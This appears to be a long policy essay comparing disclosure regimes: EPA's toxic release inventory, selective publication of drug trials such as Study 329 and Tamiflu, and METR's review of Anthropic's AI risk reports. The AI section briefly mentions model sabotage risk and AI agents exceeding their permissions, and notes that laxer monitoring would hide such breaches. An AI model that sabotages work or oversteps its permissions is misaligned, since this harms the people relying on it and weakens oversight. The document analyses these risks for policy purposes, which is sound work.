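Many of these figures are estimates. The act does not require new monitoring, and a plant can use measurements it already has or make a reasonable estimate. One method is subtraction. Suppose a factory buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent, calculates that 90,000 pounds left in its products, and sends 6,000 pounds to a recycler. It reports the remaining 4,000 pounds as released. If the products contained 2% more solvent than the factory calculated, the true release was 2,200 pounds.

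The figures go back to 1987, and EPA publishes them online with each plant's name, address and map coordinates. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense made them much easier to use with a website, Scorecard, which cost about $450,000. Visitors could type in a zip code, see which local plants released the most, and send a ready-made fax to a company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to cut releases further.

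### Investors

Economists have mostly looked for the effect of publication in share prices, using a method called an *event study*. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and compare that prediction with what happened on the day of the news. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *α* and *β* come from the company's earlier share prices. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%, the shares should rise by 0.6%. If they fall by 0.1% instead, the abnormal return is −0.7%.

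*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) applied this method to the first release of the data, in June 1989. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, and the abnormal returns were statistically significant. Investors had apparently learned something new, perhaps that a company faced cleanup costs or was badly managed.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the figures were published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. National pollution laws explain this less well than investor pressure does, because their competitors faced most of the same laws. But these companies may also have had the most wasteful plants, where emissions were cheapest to cut.

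*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) points out a statistical weakness in the share-price evidence. Event studies usually treat each company's abnormal return as independent, but EPA published every company's figures on the same day. If other news moved the shares of many polluting companies that day, a hundred falls might be little more evidence than a few. For example, with 100 companies and a correlation of just 0.05 between each pair, the uncertainty in the average is about 2.4 times what the usual formula gives.

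Bui corrected for this problem in a study of oil companies and found no significant fall in their share prices around publication dates. This makes it much less certain that investors reacted, though it does not refute Hamilton's result, which covered many industries.

### Neighbors, journalists and managers

If people living near a plant learn that it pollutes more than they thought, house prices there should fall. Bui and Christopher Mayer tested this in Massachusetts by comparing successive sale prices of the same houses with changes in reported releases. They found no statistically significant effect at the zip code level. A zip code can cover a large area, so they could have missed an effect on the few streets nearest a plant.

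Later work found that households did respond. In 1998 the EPA added several heavily polluting industries to the inventory, and their first figures became public in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland used this change to study the effect of new information, since the plants had already been polluting. In an earlier paper on house prices, Sanders found that the additional data caused households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. Neighbors may therefore react much more to a plant's first disclosure than to small changes in later years. Lower house prices do not necessarily put pressure on the polluter, and Bui notes that they could even benefit a plant, which would give it the wrong incentive.

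Neighbors can also act together, by opposing a permit or demanding a meeting with the plant's managers. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) cites a finding that releases fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental organizations. People in such states probably also vote for stricter laws, so the finding does not show how much of the drop was due to the public data.

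Journalists helped the figures reach people who would not have looked them up in a government database. Hamilton found that newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about a company's figures when those figures were higher. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that having more newspapers nearby increased coverage of a plant's emissions.

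Many corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they closely watched their competitors' disclosures to see how their own companies ranked. Filling in the form also made some managers add up their plant's chemical losses for the first time. Because companies had often paid for the chemicals that escaped, this could have led them to cut releases even if nobody outside the company had read the figures.

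### How much of the fall was real

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Graham (2002) writes in *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* that people attributed the fall to disclosure rather than to new rules and penalties. Nobody can test that claim directly, because no national figures exist from before the inventory and every large American manufacturer had to start reporting at the same time.

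Changes to the list of chemicals do not explain the fall, because Graham and Miller's calculation leaves out chemicals that EPA added or removed after 1988. It also excludes the figures for 1987, the first year of reporting, which were unreliable. Releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993 but by only 10% over the next five years. EPA officials suggested that companies had made the cheap changes first and that a booming economy then made further cuts harder.

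Other laws contributed to the decline, including the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which required new controls on toxic air pollution. Air releases made up more than half of the total and fell by 61%, but they had begun to fall before the amendments passed, so the amendments cannot explain the whole decline.

A few plants could also change the national totals for reasons unrelated to publicity. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the reduction in releases to surface water. One closed, another cut production because demand was weak, and the third installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA. When a large metal recycler raised its prices in the mid-1990s, factories sent more metal to landfills. The recycler later lowered its prices, but the amount that factories sent away for disposal on land rose another 4% between 1998 and 1999.

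Bui's study of oil refineries gives the most detailed evidence on causes. Refineries cut their toxic air releases by about 40% between 1988 and 1995 while producing more fuel. They had little scope to replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones, since crude oil makes up more than 90% of their inputs. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides, also released fewer toxic chemicals. Bui concluded that much of the reduction was a by-product of conventional regulation.

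Refineries were also cleaner, relative to their capacity, in states with numerical targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui thought the most likely way the inventory had influenced refineries was by giving state and local governments the data to regulate them.

In other industries, substitution is harder to rule out. A factory that switches from a listed solvent to an unlisted one reports a reduction even if the new solvent is just as harmful. Total toxic waste, most of which factories recycle or treat, rose by 5% between 1991 and 1999 while manufacturing output grew by 48%, so factories produced less toxic waste per unit of output.

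### Comparing the reports with the air

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported air emissions with chemical concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. When companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular company misreported. But monitors should usually have detected the large reported cuts if they were real.

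They also used *Benford's law* to look for signs of invented or careless numbers. In many natural sets of data, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. If the monitors' readings follow roughly this pattern, honest emission reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Other researchers have since applied Benford's law to the inventory and found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. However, the test can miss even large underreporting if it is consistent, because the first digits would still follow the law if every plant reported exactly half of its emissions.

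Bui described the toxic release data as "riddled with errors", including wrong addresses and totals smaller than the sum of their parts. EPA's surveys of data quality covered only about 50 plants at a time. Companies may also correct figures from past years, so a published trend can later change.

Some of the fall in releases was therefore real, and publication probably caused part of it, especially in the early years. The evidence does not show that publication caused the full 46% fall, or any particular share of it.

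### What made the figures usable

Benzene releases are reported in pounds, and each figure is listed with the plant's name and address. The reporting form changes little from year to year. People therefore need no knowledge of chemistry to compare the figures. A reporter can rank the plants in a county, and a resident can ask a manager why this year's number is higher than last year's.

Reporting releases in pounds is simple, but pounds do not measure danger. Cohen warned that figures without information on hazards could direct attention to the wrong plants. Residents also need to know how much of a chemical reaches them. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, worked with university and company scientists to measure ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. Five-day averages ranged from 50 to 172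 parts per trillion. EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. Five days of measurements cannot establish lifetime exposure, but they allow a comparison with EPA's limit that figures for pounds released do not.

Detailed figures can also reveal trade secrets. A company official told Cohen that he had tried to reconstruct his own company's production process from public data on emissions and permits, and had come within a few percentage points.

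AI risk has no common unit like the pounds used to report toxic releases. Developers choose their own dangerous-capability tests, run them under different conditions and often set vague thresholds. Named models are hard to compare over time because developers replace them often and a test that was difficult one year may be too easy the next. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares named companies every year, but it scores how much they disclose, not how dangerous their models are.

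The closest equivalent for AI might be a rate, such as how often a company's agents exceed their permissions per million tasks. A company that monitored its agents less would report a lower rate, so outsiders would also have to check the monitoring. Counting events would treat trivial and serious breaches alike, as the inventory's totals do with more and less toxic chemicals. A low rate would not rule out a rare catastrophe, just as figures on routine releases would not have predicted Bhopal. Cohen cautioned against assuming that other programs would succeed as the inventory did without knowing why it succeeded. Two possible sources of pressure, neighbors and shareholders, would be weaker for AI companies, which don't have neighbors the way a refinery does and often have no publicly traded shares.

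### The inventory in 2026

In February 2026 EPA announced the addition to the inventory of another chemical from the same family as PFOA, bringing the total from that family to 206. Plants that handle at least 100 pounds of it a year must report it, and their first reports are due in July 2027.

EPA now publishes its figures less predictably. As of November 4, 2026, according to its *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools*, the newest complete data were for 2024 and the agency had set no date for the next update. The update was not clearly late, since EPA had released the 2024 data in mid-November 2025. But EPA had not published its yearly analysis for 2024, 22 months after that year ended. The analysis for 2022 took about 15 months and the one for 2023 about 20. One of the main search tools was offline, and EPA had not updated its tool for comparing health risks since March 2024.

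EPA has also stopped publishing some of the information that puts raw figures in context. In April 2026, it released data from a separate program on toxic air pollution without cancer risk estimates for the first time in nearly 25 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026). Earlier estimates were used to map 23 sterilization plants whose ethylene oxide added to local cancer risk, and Government Executive (2026) reported that people had used the map to press for tighter limits. Residents can still look up the pollution figures, but they now need someone else to estimate the risk.

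## Unpublished drug trials and the laws on trial results

Anyone can read the pollution figures that American factories send to EPA, but drug regulators have long seen far more trial evidence than the doctors who prescribe the drugs. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it will rely on, state in advance how it will measure success, and hand over the raw data afterwards so that FDA statisticians can check the analysis. Doctors mostly read journal articles, and for decades companies could leave a disappointing trial unpublished or publish it with a measure of success that made the drug look better.

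### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. For eight of the drugs, the researchers had to use copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

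| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with FDA | Published as positive, against FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA counted 51% of all the trials as successful.

The 11 recast trials had all failed on their *primary outcome*, the measure chosen in advance as the main test of the drug. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two reported it less prominently than a more favorable one. Choosing the measure afterwards makes it much easier to find an apparent success. If a company tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a benefit by the usual statistical standard.

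The researchers also calculated the drugs' *effect size*, which is the difference between the average scores of patients on a drug and patients on a placebo (a dummy pill), divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 32% higher, at 0.41, in the journals. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' apparent advantage would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals.

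Unpublished trials account for a little more than half of this inflation. When Turner and colleagues used FDA's numbers but counted only the published trials, the effect size was 0.37. The remaining rise, from 0.37 to 0.41, came from how the articles reported their results. The drugs still beat placebo on average in FDA's data, so doctors were overestimating a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had failed to submit an article and how often journals had rejected one.

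In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues updated earlier work by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) appeared with their true result. The update put the comparable figure for the older drugs at 11%. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and disappeared in a second analysis limited to the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

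Six of the newer trials remained unpublished, five of them trials of vilazodone. The update lists no public registry number for any of the six, while all 22 trials listed with a number were published in some form. The unregistered trials may have been older, but this pattern would also be expected if companies find it harder to leave a trial unpublished when outsiders know about it. Registration did not guarantee honest reporting, however. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine each failed, and their results appeared only in a combined article that used a different statistical method and highlighted a positive finding.

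The problem may extend beyond those drugs. In November 2026, the physician Kevin Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal had published a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity as a success, although the FDA had judged it negative.

### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997, SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), recruited 275 depressed adolescents for a trial called Study 329. For eight weeks, each took the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol, the plan written before the trial, named two primary outcomes: the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale and the share of patients who improved by a set amount.

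Paroxetine failed on both. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points that could easily have been chance. The protocol had treated 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. But in 2001, Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported in a psychiatry journal that paroxetine was effective and safe for adolescents. The four outcomes they reported as significant were not in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, the four were in an "analysis plan" written before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, but GSK did not produce the plan when independent researchers asked for it.

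According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a paper on medical ghostwriting, a writer at a communications company produced every draft of the article from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's report. Keller and his co-authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten. SmithKline Beecham sent copies of it to doctors who prescribed paroxetine to young people. The FDA had not approved the drug for young people, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so the article could influence treatment without any decision by the regulator.

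### The New York settlement

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had run at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents and released only one. *New standard of disclosure set for clinical trials* (Kondro, 2004) reported that the evidence included a leaked company memo about withholding unfavorable results. According to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*, this was the first lawsuit based on the claim that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

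GSK called the charges unfounded. According to *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), published by the law firm Reed Smith, the company had given FDA the results of all its pediatric trials and had presented the available negative and inconclusive results at medical conferences. If so, GSK had not hidden the trials from the regulator, and the lawsuit concerned what it had told doctors and patients. A doctor who had not attended those conferences would probably have known only about the favorable article.

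The parties settled within three months. GSK paid $2.5 million and admitted no violation. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2004) required the company to post a summary of every trial of its drugs that it had sponsored and completed after December 27, 2000, along with older trials that could affect a doctor's judgment. For drugs already on sale, GSK had to post new results within 10 months of a trial's completion. Its chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years, and the attorney general could demand raw data for random checks.

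The payment was trivial for a company of GSK's size, but the register proved useful. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used the posted results to analyze a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials, published and unpublished. Summaries could not replace the full reports on paroxetine in children, which a separate court order made available.

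### What independent researchers found in 2015

Those reports allowed outsiders to reanalyze Study 329. In 2013, a group of researchers had proposed that independent teams publish corrected accounts of misreported trials if the sponsors would not. GSK declined to correct the 2001 article, which it said reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues then analyzed the trial according to the original protocol in *Restoring Study 329* (2015) and concluded that paroxetine had been neither effective nor safe.

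The researchers' numbers on effectiveness matched those in the company's own report, and the disagreement was over which outcomes counted. But their numbers on harm, including their counts of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behavior, changed as they got closer to the original records.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
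| Company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company's coding system had hidden some of these events under the label "emotional lability", which a reader might take to mean moodiness. The reanalysis also counted events while patients were coming off the drugs. A difference of 5 patients to 1 could easily arise by chance, but a difference of 11 to 2 would do so only about one time in 50. Le Noury and colleagues chose not to run statistical tests on harms and acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

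Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result. *Restoring Study 329* discloses that David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and that lawyers in a class action over Study 329 had paid Jon Jureidini for his analysis. The researchers put their data and code online so that others could check their work.

GSK released about 77,000 pages of patients' forms, but only through a remote computer system so slow to use that in practice one person had to do most of the reading. The team examined the forms of 93 patients, about a third of the total, choosing mainly those who had left the trial early. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Even so, the forms for the paroxetine patients recorded 23 harmful events that were not in the company's main tables.

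In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges that included promoting paroxetine unlawfully for adolescents and helping to prepare and distribute a misleading article about Study 329. The journal put no notice on the article until September 2025, when it alerted readers to unspecified concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Other publications had cited the article 451 times by then. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that a court later dismissed a suit seeking a retraction and that the journal's review was still unfinished in April 2026. The case suggests that journals cannot be relied on to correct the record quickly, even after a company settles charges involving an article.

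### The 2007 law

Congress made public reporting a general duty in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The act covers most trials that have a connection to the United States and test a drug or medical device that FDA regulates. It excludes Phase 1 trials, usually the first small tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of devices.

The organization responsible for a trial must register it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry names the primary outcome, so readers can later see whether a journal article has replaced it with another. (A similar duty to register tests in advance is one option for AI.) The organization must post results, including harmful events, within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. It can delay for up to two more years if it is still seeking approval for the product.

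The original requirement to post results left out products that FDA never approved. A 2016 regulation extended it to most of these products, for trials completed after the regulation took effect in January 2017. Results for an abandoned drug matter because another company may later test a similar drug on people without knowing why the first one failed. The act still requires only summary tables, which would not have let outsiders recode the suicidal events in Study 329.

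The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day. The daily fines start only if the violation continues for 30 days after a formal notice from the agency, so a sponsor that never receives a notice owes no daily fines, however late it is. The government can also withhold grant money from trials it funds.

### Who posts results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Of these, 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all by September 2019. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. Many of the missing results were therefore probably due to poor administration rather than an effort to protect sales, although unpublished trials mislead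 doctors in either case.

Almost two decades after the act passed, an FDA analysis found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the website (Clinical Leader, 2026), compared with 36% in the 2020 study. The two analyses selected trials differently, so the improvement is uncertain. On March 30, 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking for voluntary compliance and imposing no penalty. Some recipients may have already submitted results that had not yet passed the website's quality checks.

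The agency had rarely gone further. According to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing on the reminders by the law firm McDermott, FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices, and had never imposed a fine. Turner and colleagues cited a public tracker's estimate of more than $5 billion in uncollected fines. That figure is theoretical, because daily fines start only after a formal notice and FDA would have had to send thousands of them.

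A rule made by medical journals worked faster than the government's. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced they would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. Turner and colleagues reported that registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. Researchers want to publish in those journals, so the journals could penalize them without an investigation or court. However, many journals that officially follow the rule have continued to publish unregistered trials, and the rule does not affect sponsors that do not want to publish.

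### How reviewers obtained the Tamiflu reports

Governments bought large stocks of the influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in the 2000s, partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications in a pandemic. The British government spent £424 million on it, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to Clinical Trial Information and the Stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). The evidence that Tamiflu prevented such complications came largely from a 2003 article that combined ten trials paid for by Roche, the drug's maker. The article reported 59% fewer hospital admissions among patients who took Tamiflu.

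Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on that article in its 2006 review. In 2009 the Japanese pediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never been published in full, so Cochrane's reviewers could not have checked them. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered it on condition that they sign a confidentiality agreement, but they refused to sign. The company then publicly promised full reports but sent only their opening parts.

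The reviewers wanted *clinical study reports*, the detailed accounts that companies write for regulators. A single report can be thousands of pages long and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and tables of individual harms. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, released more than 20,000 pages of the Tamiflu reports under its rules on public access to documents. In 2013, after a long campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal *The BMJ*, Roche provided full reports without conditions.

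For the new Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Preventing and Treating Influenza in Healthy Adults and Children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) used these reports instead of journal articles. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer treated patients reported pneumonia, but this effect disappeared in trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it. The drug also caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults treated.

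Other researchers disagreed with part of this conclusion. *Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) used Roche's patient-level data and found 63% fewer hospital admissions among patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Roche had funded the group that sponsored the analysis. Cochrane's reviewers had counted everyone treated, reasoning that doctors usually prescribe the drug before a test confirms influenza and that the drug might affect the test. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) looked at confirmed cases in 15 trials and found no clear reduction in admissions.

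Full access therefore did not settle whether Tamiflu keeps people out of the hospital. But it let both sides argue from the same evidence, and it showed that the benefit governments had spent heavily on was much less certain than the 2003 article had suggested.

### Europe's publication policy

In 2007, EMA had refused to give two Danish researchers such reports on two weight-loss drugs, arguing that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, examined the reports in 2010 and found no commercially confidential information in them. EMA released them and adopted a policy of granting access on request, which the Tamiflu reviewers then used.

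In October 2014, six months after the new Tamiflu review, EMA decided to publish reports without waiting for a request. The policy applies to applications for approval submitted since January 2015. EMA publishes the reports after it approves or refuses the application, or after the company withdraws it. Companies can propose removing commercially confidential passages, but EMA decides whether to accept their reasons. It also removes details that could identify patients, and it does not publish the patient-level data that Dobson and colleagues used.

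Two American companies sued EMA in 2013 over its release of documents on request. They later dropped their cases, and in 2020 the EU's highest court rejected similar challenges from two other companies. It ruled that a company must show specifically how disclosure would harm it. That standard is stricter than the one EPA applied for years to claims that a chemical's identity was secret.

The first reports appeared in October 2016. Brexit forced EMA to move from London to Amsterdam, and in late 2018 it suspended publication for new products because it could not spare the staff. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines and resumed more widely in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contained a new active substance. FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves, which Turner and colleagues relied on, but it does not routinely publish the companies' reports. It did so in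 a small pilot program from 2018 to 2020.

### Side effects after approval

Even complete trial results leave out some dangers. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. The law therefore requires companies to keep reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale.

In the United States, a company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning about a serious side effect that the drug's label doesn't list. It sends other reports in batches, every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year. The EU also sets a 15-day limit for serious side effects, whether or not the label lists them, and allows 90 days for the rest. The company must report a suspected case even if it doubts that the drug caused it, which leaves less room for the kind of judgment that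 led Boeing not to tell the FAA about its broken alert.

In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) found that companies missed the 15-day deadline in about 10% of cases between 2004 and 2014. Companies were more likely to be late when the patient had died. Some of those cases may have needed more investigation, but the rule requires companies to send the first report promptly and add details later.

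Far more cases never reach the company. American doctors have no general duty to report side effects of drugs, and patients may not connect a symptom with a drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with other evidence of how many side effects had occurred. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. The median was 85% in studies of particular serious reactions.

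Reports of individual cases work best for unusual injuries, because a few cases of a rare liver failure can be enough to raise suspicion. They work poorly when a drug makes a common illness more common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its older users might have had one anyway, so a doctor treating a single patient could not have known whether the drug was responsible. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found serious blood-clotting events, mainly heart attacks and strokes, in 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug and 26 of 1,299 on placebo.

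Suicidal behavior in depressed adolescents is just as hard to interpret case by case, so the best evidence on paroxetine came from trials. The UK's medicines regulator spent more than four years investigating whether GSK had withheld evidence that the drug increased the risk of suicidal behavior in patients under 18. In 2008 it concluded that GSK should have reported the evidence sooner, but that prosecutors could not bring a case because the reporting rules did not clearly cover trials in patients for whom the drug was not approved.

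## Outside review of Anthropic's risk claims

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study internal records of how fast the company's models were improving. METR agreed to let Anthropic remove any non-public information from its published findings. Cochrane's reviewers had refused to sign a similar confidentiality agreement when Roche offered them its Tamiflu data. METR saw far more than outsiders normally do, but most of the evidence behind its conclusions is still secret.

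### What the risk reports claim

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. The first, a pilot from 2025, concerned sabotage by the models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible".

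Later reports also cover automated research. A model that speeds up AI research can help build a stronger model, which may speed up research again, leaving less time to test each model. Anthropic's safety framework therefore includes an early warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress at the old rate would take one year.

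Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling the speed of some of the work. If AI lets researchers write code five times as fast, but each experiment still takes a week on the same computers, progress may speed up only a little. The share of code that a model writes is therefore weak evidence of whether a company has reached the threshold.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

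Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but without METR's outside review, readers of the report would have trusted the survey too much. METR also published a second version of its review to match corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but told readers to rely on the first version.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next report in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz praised it for revealing a lot of new information that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. It also wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

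METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

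The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Anthropic stated publicly, and fairly clearly, that it had not crossed its threshold. This matched its central estimate, but the private report left open the possibility that it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then.

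### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published that review on November 5 along with a longer assessment of its own. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own list of the data, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, also includes forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

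The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

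Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes a test. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it may not apply to more complex real-world work.

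METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could therefore depend on whether it counted every cause of faster progress or only AI.

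### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

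Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further. Mowshowitz quotes her view, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

METR's work may have sped up the announcement, but the dates don't prove it, because Anthropic had already told investors that the moment was near. The prospectus may also have mattered, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. A company faces less legal danger from a risk report it publishes voluntarily.

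### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

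Without that right, readers could have mistaken the test scores for METR's whole case. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it.

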